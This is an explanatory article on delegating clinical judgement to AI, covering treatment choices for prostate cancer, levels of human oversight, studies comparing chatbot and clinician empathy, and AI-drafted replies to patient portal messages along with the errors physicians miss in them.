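# Designing AI for clinical and other discretionary judgements that involve empathy and value trade-offs

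## What is delegated when AI takes part in a judgement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in a growing number of decisions about people. In medicine they read scans, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and draft advice; courts, child protection services and benefits offices also use them. Some decisions have a correct answer that someone can check afterwards, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. In others, the evidence leaves more than one reasonable option, and people differ in what they want. Whoever decides may also have to answer for the result and talk with someone who is frightened. A system that does one part of this work well may do nothing for the rest, so it is useful to distinguish the parts.

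### Two men with the same cancer

Andrew Parsons, a University of Virginia physician who studies how doctors choose treatment, describes an illustrative case in an article that NDTV republished in 2026. Marcus and Tomás, both 68, have just learned that they have early-stage prostate cancer. Biopsies show that each man has a slow-growing tumour that has not spread beyond the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now, which risks urinary incontinence and changes to sexual function, or choose active surveillance, which means regular tests and biopsies, with treatment only if the tumour grows.

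Marcus has no other serious illness, so a slow tumour has years to become dangerous. He also copes badly with uncertainty and cannot stop thinking about a cancer that doctors are monitoring but not treating. He chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumour does, and he has seen a friend diminished by radiation. He is relieved when his doctor, who has looked after his heart for years, recommends surveillance.

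The statistics behind both choices come from ProtecT, a British trial. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,643 men whom the trial had randomly assigned to one of those three courses. (More than 82,000 men took the initial blood test, a number Parsons mistakenly gives for the men with the disease whom the study followed.) After a median of 15 years, about 3 in 100 had died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference between the groups, although the cancer had spread in about twice as many of the monitored men. Treatment also had side effects. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports that after 12 years about a quarter of the surgery group were wearing pads for urinary leakage, compared with about a tenth of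 the monitored group.

The trial applies better to Marcus than to Tomás. It enrolled only men with a life expectancy of at least ten years, so Tomás's advanced heart failure would probably have excluded him. Among men of 65 and over, those in the monitoring group had a higher risk of dying from the cancer than those in the treatment groups, so Marcus has somewhat more reason to choose treatment than the main result suggests. A doctor or chatbot that gave both men the same summary of the trial would mislead each of them a little.

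### The parts of the judgement

The two men share a diagnosis but differ over treatment, so it is fairly easy to see what goes into the decision besides the diagnosis.

The work begins with gathering the patient's story. Tomás's heart failure is in his medical record, where any system with access could find it, but his friend's experience of radiation probably isn't. His doctor knows about it because she knows him, and Marcus's doctor knows about his dread of waiting for the same reason. Either man might well tell a chatbot these things if it asked a suitable question, so there is no reason to think that only a human could find them out. But the question has to come up, and the answer has to reach whoever is choosing the treatment.

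In the textbook order, diagnosis comes next. According to Parsons, experienced doctors match a patient against "illness scripts", mental summaries of what a disease looks like, who tends to get it and how it progresses. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, do something similar, because medical writing repeatedly pairs the same symptoms with the same disease names. The diagnosis in the story is settled, but diagnoses are often less certain in practice. Hamdy and colleagues report that, of the 488 ProtecT men who had their prostate removed within 12 months of joining the trial, 32% had a higher tumour grade (a measure of how aggressive the cells look) than their biopsy had shown.

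Management reasoning is deciding on a patient's tests, treatment and follow-up, as distinct from naming the disease. For Marcus and Tomás it involves a discretionary judgement, a decision for which rules and evidence leave several defensible options, so someone must choose and give reasons. Rules can still determine when to review such a decision. In ProtecT, a rise of at least 50% within 12 months in a monitored man's blood level of the protein prostate-specific antigen (PSA) triggered a review, as did any concern on his part or his clinician's. The rule left open whether the review would lead to continued monitoring, further tests or treatment. By the end of the follow-up, 61% of the men in the monitoring group had undergone surgery or radiotherapy. Tomás will probably face several choices too, so a tool that helped him only on the day of his diagnosis would miss the later ones.

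The two men can reasonably choose differently because they face a value trade-off, a choice in which gaining one good, such as longer life, means giving up another, such as continence. People weigh these goods differently. Marcus risks his continence and sexual function to be rid of the cancer and the waiting. Tomás accepts a higher chance that the cancer will spread to keep the health he has left. Better data would make the odds of each outcome more precise, but they would not show how much a year of leakage should count against a year of worry. When reporting their results, Donovan and colleagues set no threshold for a clinically relevant difference, so that patients and clinicians could decide for themselves.

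Telling the patient is a separate task, and how it is done can influence the choice. A doctor can truthfully say that about 97 men in 100 do not die of this cancer within 15 years, or that monitoring doubles the chance of spread, and the two statements will probably lead the same man toward different choices. Who is speaking also matters. Tomás hears the recommendation from someone who has cared for him through a worse illness, which probably contributes to his relief.

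Someone must also be accountable for the outcome, which means explaining the decision, bearing its consequences and putting things right. If Tomás's cancer spreads, his doctor will have to tell him why they waited and arrange his further care, and she may have to defend herself before a court or a licensing board. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients in this sense, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

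These parts are harder to separate in a hospital than in theory. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) discusses the example of sepsis in children, a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. The current criteria for children require a suspected or confirmed infection, and in practice "suspected" means that a physician ordered a microbiological test. The diagnosis therefore depends on an earlier management decision, and physicians are known to order these tests too often. A model trained on records labelled this way learns in part when doctors order tests. A hospital that delegates the diagnosis to this model also adopts some of those doctors' habits, probably unintentionally.

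### How far a person stays involved

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The tool cannot order a biopsy. The endocrinologist must either accept its output or override it and justify the override in writing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

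With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person monitors it and can intervene. In automated insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes, for example, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software adjusts the flow of insulin, and the wearer responds to alarms and can take over. Most of these pumps still need the wearer to enter meals, so they combine the two arrangements. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, the pump keeps dosing, whereas the thyroid patient gets no biopsy.

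Under full autonomy, no person approves the individual decision or is on hand to correct it. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, analyses photographs of the retina from adults with diabetes. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, and no clinician has to read the images first. The decision is narrow, and a specialist can check the answer. Autonomy over wider areas of care may be near. In August 2026, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* described autonomous AI care as poised to grow rapidly in Utah without any real regulatory framework.

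Different parts of a judgement can have different levels, so assigning one of these levels to a whole system is not enough. IDx-DR screens autonomously, but an eye specialist decides on the treatment. A urology clinic could let software take Marcus's history unsupervised, require a pathologist to confirm its reading of the biopsy, and keep it out of the conversation about surgery.

The level also records only who has the power to stop a decision, not whether that person can use it. According to a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. An endocrinologist with a full waiting room may have the authority to challenge an output but lack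 the time to assess it.

Whether a person can contribute anything depends partly on how developers build the tool. Human-centred design means building a system around the needs, tasks and limits of the people who use it or are affected by it, and testing it with them. Sokol and colleagues argue that most "decision support" is not designed this way. They say developers give doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own, add an explanation, and rely on a human in the loop to make up for the tool's shortcomings. In their example, two patients have the same measurements at one moment, but one is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A model given only the data from that moment makes the same prediction for both. Some models also use laboratory results as if they were available when a nurse took the sample, hours before any doctor could have read them.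 A developer who had watched doctors at work would be less likely to make either error, since doctors spend much of their time following how a patient changes. However, Sokol and colleagues are proposing a research programme, and they do not report a trial showing that tools built on it improve care.

### AI and physicians in late 2026

AI systems now match or outperform physicians at diagnosing written cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on material that included 76 emergency department cases. At triage, when doctors have the least information, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The model worked from text alone, and the researchers call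 for prospective clinical trials. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such studies to licensing examinations, which isolate complex reasoning and do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. There is still little evidence that AI advice improves patients' health.

Physicians and investors draw very different conclusions from this. The American Medical Association (AMA) says in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) that individual tasks will change while physicians keep their responsibility for clinical judgement. The ACP (2026) likewise wants AI to augment clinical decisions and preserve physicians' judgement, and its 2024 policy would limit AI to "a supportive role".

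Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that AI alone is likely to do the cognitive work of medicine better than physicians, even physicians who use AI. The cognitive work they mean is taking the history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

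Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to relying on a clinician in the loop as a safeguard, because this assumes that busy doctors can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* article in which Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight largely symbolic, because time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong) often reduce it to a cursory approval.

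## Empathetic communication

In 13 of the 15 studies reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), raters found chatbots' written replies to patients more empathic than those of health professionals. This is evidence against what experts used to think. The Topol Review of 2019, which the UK government commissioned to plan the health service's use of technology, called empathy and compassion skills that AI cannot replicate. Emanuel and Khosla do not include comforting a frightened patient in the cognitive work they expect AI to do better than physicians. People disagree about what the 15 studies show, largely because they mean different things by empathy.

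### The four parts of empathy

In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos distinguishes four parts of empathy, each of which can exist without the others. Affective empathy is feeling something of what another person feels. Cognitive empathy is understanding how a situation looks to them. Communicative empathy is expressing, in words, tone or gesture, that one understands their situation. Moral empathy is letting a person's own view of their suffering change what one does for them. For example, a doctor can understand a patient but express it badly, or express it well without letting it change her advice.

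Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, recalls a patient she saw as a medical student. The woman had abdominal pain and constipation, and Chida thought she had irritable bowel syndrome. Chida's supervisor asked the patient the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the ground. He said she seemed worried and asked what she was thinking. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and the patient was afraid that she had it too.

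The likely diagnosis stayed the same, but the doctor spent the next 15 minutes on her fears, her future colon cancer screening and why he still suspected a harmless cause. He needed cognitive empathy to read her face and communicative empathy to ask about it gently. He showed moral empathy by changing the visit to suit what she told him. Affective empathy is harder to find in the story, though the supervisor thought it came first. He told Chida that a doctor who cares gets a feel for where to look.

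This is only one anecdote, and a standard question about cancer in the family would have brought up the sister, though perhaps not the fear. Some patients may also tell a machine things they keep from a doctor. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) cites studies in which people disclosed more to AI than to humans because they feared human judgement. A text chatbot cannot see a lowered gaze, but an embarrassed patient may need less coaxing to type than to speak.

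Trust probably depends on several parts of empathy together. Chida's patient answered a doctor who had known her for a long time, and Tomás's doctor also knew him well. The moral part is easy to see in his case, because a different man with the same tumour would have had a different conversation and perhaps a different plan. If his doctor had said how hard this must be and then recited the standard options, she would have shown little more than communicative empathy.

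Lantos thinks the usual tests of empathy mainly measure this communicative part. He cites the writer Leslie Jamison, who used to play patients in medical students' examinations. Students earned marks for shallow expressions of understanding, which Jamison found worse than nothing. If Lantos is right, a chatbot could score well on such a test without having the other three parts.

### How chatbots' replies compare with clinicians'

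Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies, one from 2023 and the rest from 2024, that compared chatbots built on large language models with health professionals, using messages or questions from real patients. The chatbots generally did better on empathy, except in two dermatology studies, where the dermatologists did better. Thirteen studies, including one of those two, gave enough data to combine, and all 13 tested versions of ChatGPT. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

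The studies used different rating scales, so the reviewers could not simply average the scores. They first converted each study's result to a common unit:

d = (average AI rating − average human rating) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A d of 0 gives 50%, and a d of 0.87 gives 73%, the figure Howcroft and colleagues report. The two ends of the confidence interval give 65% and 80%. The reviewers also translate the difference into roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

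These averages combine very different results. ChatGPT was ahead by 2.08 standard deviations in replies to complaints at a hospital in Singapore and behind by 0.99 in one of the dermatology studies. The reviewers' measure of inconsistency, I², was 97%, so chance accounts for almost none of the variation between studies. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5 (1.03 against 0.51), although that gap could be due to chance. All these models are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

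The raters were clinicians, students, lay people or patients with the same illness, all judging replies to other people's questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, most often a single question with a five-point scale. In the exception, by Maida and colleagues, people with multiple sclerosis rated answers from ChatGPT and from neurologists on the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, a validated ten-item questionnaire. ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. This difference of 0.15 standard deviations is the smallest in the pool and means ChatGPT had about a 54% chance of receiving the higher rating. The study used only four patient questions, so it cannot overturn the others, but it suggests that the size of the advantage depends a good deal on how researchers measure empathy.

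AI's measured advantage in empathy depends on which humans it is compared with. The best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer strangers without pay. Clinicians who did not know the source of each reply judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. (Lantos mistakenly writes that patients did the rating.) Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies reviewed. GPT-4 scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the clinicians in internal medicine, while the dermatologists scored 0.99 higher than the AI. I² does not show which result is more typical, and two studies are too few to show whether the AI advantage persists when the clinician knows the patient.

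*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) examines what the raters were responding to. Trained coders scored the physician's and the chatbot's replies to 65 of Ayers's questions without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings, more reassurance and more signs of having listened. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and the chatbot 1.11.

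Length probably explains part of this. The chatbot in Ayers's study wrote 211 words on average, and the physicians wrote 52. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of surgeons and their staff, but the scores of its brief replies did not differ significantly from theirs. The unequal lengths reflect practice, since busy doctors do send patients short replies and a chatbot can easily write four times as much. The advantage is real for the patient even if it comes from the chatbot having more time rather than understanding more.

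All the comparisons used text, so they left out tone of voice, nods and silences, and whatever a clinician learns by looking at the patient. Chida's supervisor, for example, could not have noticed the lowered gaze in an email. Most also covered only a single reply, whereas a consultation goes back and forth. Results for longer exchanges are mixed. Patient actors have given high empathy ratings to AMIE, a Google research system that conducts whole consultations by text. Yan and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in empathy overall between ChatGPT and gastroenterologists (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5), but raters found ChatGPT less empathic on excerpts from consultations with several turns.

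That last result comes from *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter et al., 2026), a second, broader review that also covers how well patients understand and like what they read. It pools four studies and finds a difference of 1.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60. At least three of the four studies are also in the earlier review, so this result adds little independent confirmation. Richter and colleagues found no randomised trials of the effect on communication.

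Their review shows why empathy ratings need a companion measure of accuracy. In a study by Armbruster and colleagues (2024), physicians flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but patients rated even those highly, so a kind tone evidently did not help them tell good advice from bad. This is not a reason to prefer the human experts in that study, who gave more harmful answers than ChatGPT. People may also prefer the less empathic source. In a study of questions about autism by He and colleagues (2024), raters gave ChatGPT the higher empathy score, but 46.9% preferred the physicians' answers and 34.9% preferred ChatGPT's.

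### What happens when people know it is AI

In 14 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters did not know whether a person or a chatbot had written each reply. Patients will often know or suspect which it was, so researchers have also tested how this affects people's reactions to the replies.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four medical exchanges across two experiments, on topics such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. They told one group that a physician had written the advice, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a physician and AI had worked together. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations and the joint label lowered them by 0.26, so a physician's involvement did not remove the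 penalty. By the conversion above, a rating from the physician group would be higher than one from the AI group about 58% of the time. The second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK population, gave similar results, and people were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation of their own, then sent them a reply from a human or from AI, sometimes with a false label. Recipients felt more heard by the AI's replies, but less heard by any reply they believed was from AI. When the labels were true, people felt about equally heard by AI and humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). In that paper's own experiments, raters judged AI replies more compassionate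 than human ones, including those from trained crisis responders, even when they knew the source. However, those raters were reading replies to other people.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, isolated the effect of the label more thoroughly. In nine studies, 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Those who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading it. The effect held across reply lengths, response delays and models. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also rated the reply lower. So even if a clinician hides an AI's involvement, patients may come to suspect it and value the reply less.

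Ruben and colleagues combined the two questions by varying both who had really written a medical reply and whom the readers believed had written it. Their 1,454 participants each read one reply and imagined being the patient. These are the average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Actual author | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

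Replacing the physician's text with the chatbot's raised the rating by about one point, whichever label it had. Replacing the chatbot label with the physician label raised it by about 0.3. When both were labelled correctly, the chatbot's replies were still rated higher (3.30 to 2.58) and trusted more (3.58 to 3.12). However, the physicians' replies came from the same Reddit forum, and Ruben and colleagues acknowledge that these are unlikely to represent how doctors write to their own patients. Better replies from physicians could close the gap, but the chatbot label would still lower the chatbot's rating.

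Later work broadly repeats this pattern. A preregistered experiment from 2026, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, measured credibility instead of empathy. Participants gave more credence to advice they thought came from a nurse, but the label mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. The penalty also extends to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's empathy at 4.00 with no mention of AI and at 3.80 when they learned that the physician used it for administration. The drop is small, but it counts slightly against the idea that AI should do the paperwork so that doctors can seem more human.

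When people can choose between empathy from a human and from an AI, they tend to choose the human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly offered participants a human or an AI reply to an imagined situation, and always told them truthfully which was which. In the first three studies, people chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies higher, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. The preference for humans is consistent but modest, so a clinic that offered only human or only AI replies would disappoint many patients.

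### Whether a machine can have empathy

The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern has argued, in part with the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather, that empathic AI faces obstacles in principle, which better engineering would not remove. The argument starts from Halpern's view of empathy in medicine. Lantos summarises it as a form of emotional reasoning in which a doctor uses imagination, medical knowledge and careful listening to grasp what an illness means in a patient's life. Feelings contribute to this reasoning because a doctor moved by a patient's fear will pay attention to different things, much as Chida's supervisor described.

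The argument then holds that present AI systems have no feelings and no stake in how the patient fares. Training on more conversations gives them more examples of how people express concern, which can improve their wording, but it does not make them feel concern. On this view, they lack the emotional part of the reasoning, so they can supply only the expression of empathy. Some critics add that presenting this to patients as real empathy is deceptive.

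Lantos also argues that a physician who could respond to a patient's suffering and chooses not to is failing that patient, whereas a chatbot has no such choice. The patient's situation therefore differs between the two, even if the words are identical. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023) that if part of the comfort lies in knowing that another person cares, the same message loses some of its value once the recipient learns that no person was behind it.

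Defenders of AI empathy tend to accept that AI does not feel empathy. Wenger and colleagues agree that it cannot share anyone's experience and has no genuine motive to relieve suffering. Yet two of them, Cameron and Inzlicht, had earlier co-written *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), which argues that support should be judged by what it does for the recipient. If a frightened person feels comforted and understood, it may matter little whether the source felt anything. AI also does not tire, is available at any hour and does not avoid people whose troubles are draining to hear.

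Howick (2025), who co-wrote the Howcroft review, adds in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that the human alternative is often poor. He notes that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records, and that at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. He thinks health systems have made doctors work like robots and should not be surprised that robots do it better. But he draws a different conclusion from Inzlicht's. He wants AI to take over administration so that doctors have time to be empathic, and he doubts that any machine could sit in silence with a dying patient or hold a frightened child's hand in a way that makes the child feel safe.

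The experiments show that both the text of a message and its source affect how supported readers feel. Changing the label on an identical message reliably has an effect, so the source matters. But readers in Ruben's study gave honestly labelled chatbot replies the higher rating, so in that study the text mattered more.

In the published version of their study, Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This fits Halpern's and Perry's arguments well, since it is what one would expect if people discount claims of feeling from something that has no feelings. It also suggests that a chatbot should say what it has understood about the patient's situation and avoid saying that it feels the patient's pain. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly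 advises that a system can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a feeling clinician.

Other details fit the defenders' reply better. In the Wenger study, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, even though they knew which ones were AI. They seem to have judged effort by the text itself, although one might expect people to value a human message partly because someone took trouble over it.

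Howick's burnout explanation is plausible but largely untested. The reviews compare replies but do not show that exhausted clinicians write worse ones than rested clinicians. In Wenger's first two studies, the AI also outscored undergraduate research assistants, so burnout cannot fully explain the gap. When the researchers instead used replies from crisis responders and human replies that earlier raters had selected as highly empathic, the AI's lead fell from over 0.8 points to about 0.2. Better human writing therefore removes most of the gap, but this result does not show why the other replies were worse.

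These experiments do not refute Halpern, because they measure the impression a message makes, and her claim is about reasoning with a patient over the course of an illness. To test it, researchers would need to follow patients through repeated consultations and see whether their doctors or an AI system found out more of what mattered to them, and whether their care changed as a result. The experiments' ratings also cannot establish the defenders' larger claim that feeling supported is enough. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, points out that a parent's empathy has value for a child whether or not the child thinks it genuine. The authors use this against Perry's emphasis on the recipient's attitude. But it also counts against relying entirely on how supported the recipient feels, since a good parent's empathy includes doing things for a child that the child may not appreciate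 at the time.

### Which parts AI could take on

Expressing empathy in writing is the best candidate for delegation to AI. Chatbots can acknowledge a worry and explain a result at length without seeming rushed, and most raters like what they write. The remaining doubts are whether patients' health improves and how the effect changes when patients are told that AI wrote the text. Disclosure also matters when a clinician sends a message that AI drafted, because the patient may think the sympathy is the clinician's own. The case for delegating spoken communication is weaker because the Howcroft review found no study comparing voice chatbots with clinicians.

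Part of cognitive empathy can seemingly be delegated to AI. A system can ask every patient what worries them most, which a hurried doctor may forget to do, and put the answer in the record. People disagree about whether it can notice a worry that the patient does not mention. Chida accepts that AI can process facial expressions once someone presents them to it, but doubts that it can decide what deserves attention. A video system might well have flagged her patient's lowered gaze, but it would also flag patients who were merely tired or shy, and it would still have to ask about the lowered gaze in a way that got an answer.

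Nobody in this debate claims that current chatbots have affective empathy. The disagreement is about whether patients need it, which may depend on the occasion. A patient who wants a blood test explained may not care whether the explainer feels anything, while a patient who has just learned that he is dying may care a great deal. Perry makes a similar distinction in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, saying that people still want a human in moments that require deep emotional connection.

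Moral empathy is the most disputed part and has the least evidence. In one sense a system can plainly do it, since a chatbot that learns about Tomás's friend and the radiation can take that experience into account in its suggestions. Lantos would say that the chatbot is still processing an input, while a doctor changed by the story will go on treating Tomás differently in ways nobody specified. For the patient, much depends on whether the information reaches the person making the decision. Marcus could tell a chatbot at three in the morning that he can't stop thinking about his cancer, and would probably get a kinder and longer reply than a urologist could send. But if his urologist never learns this, she may recommend years of monitoring the next day.

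## AI-drafted messages sent by clinicians

Marcus's urologist would learn of his worry if he wrote to her instead of to a chatbot. Many US health systems let patients message their clinicians through a portal, a secure website linked to the medical record, and answering takes up much of clinicians' time. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* reports that Timothy Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, can receive roughly 500 messages in a week, which keep him working until 9:30 at night. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians manage their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

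### The path of one message

Suppose Marcus writes that he has barely slept since his biopsy and can't stop thinking about the cancer. The software passes his message to a model, along with a summary of his record, with details such as his age, current problems, recent visits and medications. The model drafts a reply, which his urologist sees when she opens the message. She can send the draft as it is, edit it, or discard it and write her own. Marcus receives the reply under her name.

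This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, because nothing reaches Marcus until his urologist sends it. The model does much of the typing, while she decides what is clinically appropriate, including whether to phone him instead, and remains accountable for the advice. Having to read his message before judging a reply should also keep her informed, but she may read the draft first, find it reasonable and only glance at what he wrote.

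### What the drafts contain

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies in detail. The Dartmouth team included Burdick and the computer scientist Sarah Preum. Three small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, drafted replies to all 700 test messages. Three larger ones, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted replies only to the 100 that were partly synthetic, to protect patients' privacy. News reports mention more than 146,000 portal conversations, but the researchers set aside about 144,000 of these for training.

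The researchers used a classifier to sort each reply's sentences into themes. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each theme, averaged over the three small models. "Theme prompt" means the model's instructions described the themes. TADPOLE, the researchers' own method, trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies built around the themes.

| Theme | Clinicians | Unadapted models | Theme prompt | TADPOLE |
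|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85 | 94 | 95 | 99 |
| Questions about symptoms | 36 | 2 | 26 | 29 |
| Questions about medication | 30 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Medical assessment | 34 | 89 | 94 | 28 |
| Medical planning (tests or treatment) | 19 | 82 | 79 | 31 |

The unadapted drafts were warm and usually offered an assessment and a plan, but they rarely asked questions. Preum told Connecticut Public that clinicians narrow down a diagnosis by asking questions, such as when a pain started, whereas the models tend to go straight to the cause and a remedy. A draft to Marcus might express sympathy, explain that anxiety is common after a cancer diagnosis and suggest ways to sleep better, but it probably wouldn't ask whether he could live with years of monitoring.

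The claim that the models over-diagnose and over-treat rests on these frequencies, which do not show that any particular diagnosis was wrong. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap between the models and the clinicians. Nurses wrote 300 of the clinicians' replies, and nurses may tend to leave diagnosis and treatment to physicians. They also used a form with a separate box for each theme, which probably prompted some of their questions. Even so, the form and the nurses' role are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 2% and 36%.

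Asking questions and holding back a diagnosis were separate problems. Training the small models on the 144,000 past conversations cut assessments to 23% of drafts but left questions about symptoms at 2%. The theme prompt raised questions to 26% but left assessments at 94%. Only TADPOLE improved both, but Preum still thinks the models' questions are probably not as good as clinicians'.

Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing a draft would save. A second model compared each draft with the clinician's reply and counted the matching sentences (M), the sentences a clinician would delete (D) and those she would have to add (A). From these counts they calculated:

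precision = M ÷ (M + D)

recall = M ÷ (M + A)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A draft that needed no changes would score 1. The best of the larger models, Gemini with the theme prompt, scored 0.26, and the best small model scored 0.25. The researchers interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in edits. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wanted to say, but only 20% of their content matched the clinicians' replies. Burdick said in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that a physician who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more effort than if she wrote it from scratch. On this measure, even the best drafts need about that much editing.

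However, a low score does not necessarily mean a bad draft. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians disagree about what to include. For example, some think that instructions for what to do if symptoms get worse burden patients more than they help. A model that wrote exactly like one good doctor would therefore still produce drafts that another doctor would change a lot.

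Drafts also vary from system to system. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts for 51 messages. It found that clinicians preferred drafts from two models run by their institution to drafts from Epic, a widely used electronic record system. The differences were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness.

### Errors that clinicians miss

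Clinicians can correct only the errors they notice in AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice them, in a simulation described by Medical Economics. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

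PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four errors in AI-drafted messages. At least 13 missed each error, only one corrected all four, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

The sample was small and the patients were fictitious. The simulation covered only replies that began as AI drafts, so it did not measure how many of the same danger signs these physicians would have missed when writing alone. Errors may be harder to catch in real inboxes, because they are probably rarer there than four in 18 and, as Biro and colleagues point out, complacency increases as a system becomes more reliable. If one draft in 100 contained a serious error, a physician with 500 messages a week would receive five such drafts. At the simulation's rate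 of missed errors, she would send about three of them.

Evidence from real use is somewhat more reassuring. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated check of 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The check found 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded, so clinicians were evidently rejecting many of the worse drafts, including some that contained another patient's data. But the drafts they used still had about one error for every four messages, which they had to catch while editing. Some of these errors were minor, as the check counted a lack of empathy as an error.

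### Time saved and burden felt

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafting published between 2023 and 2025. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited almost all of those they used. Although the main purpose of AI drafting is to save time, measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened.

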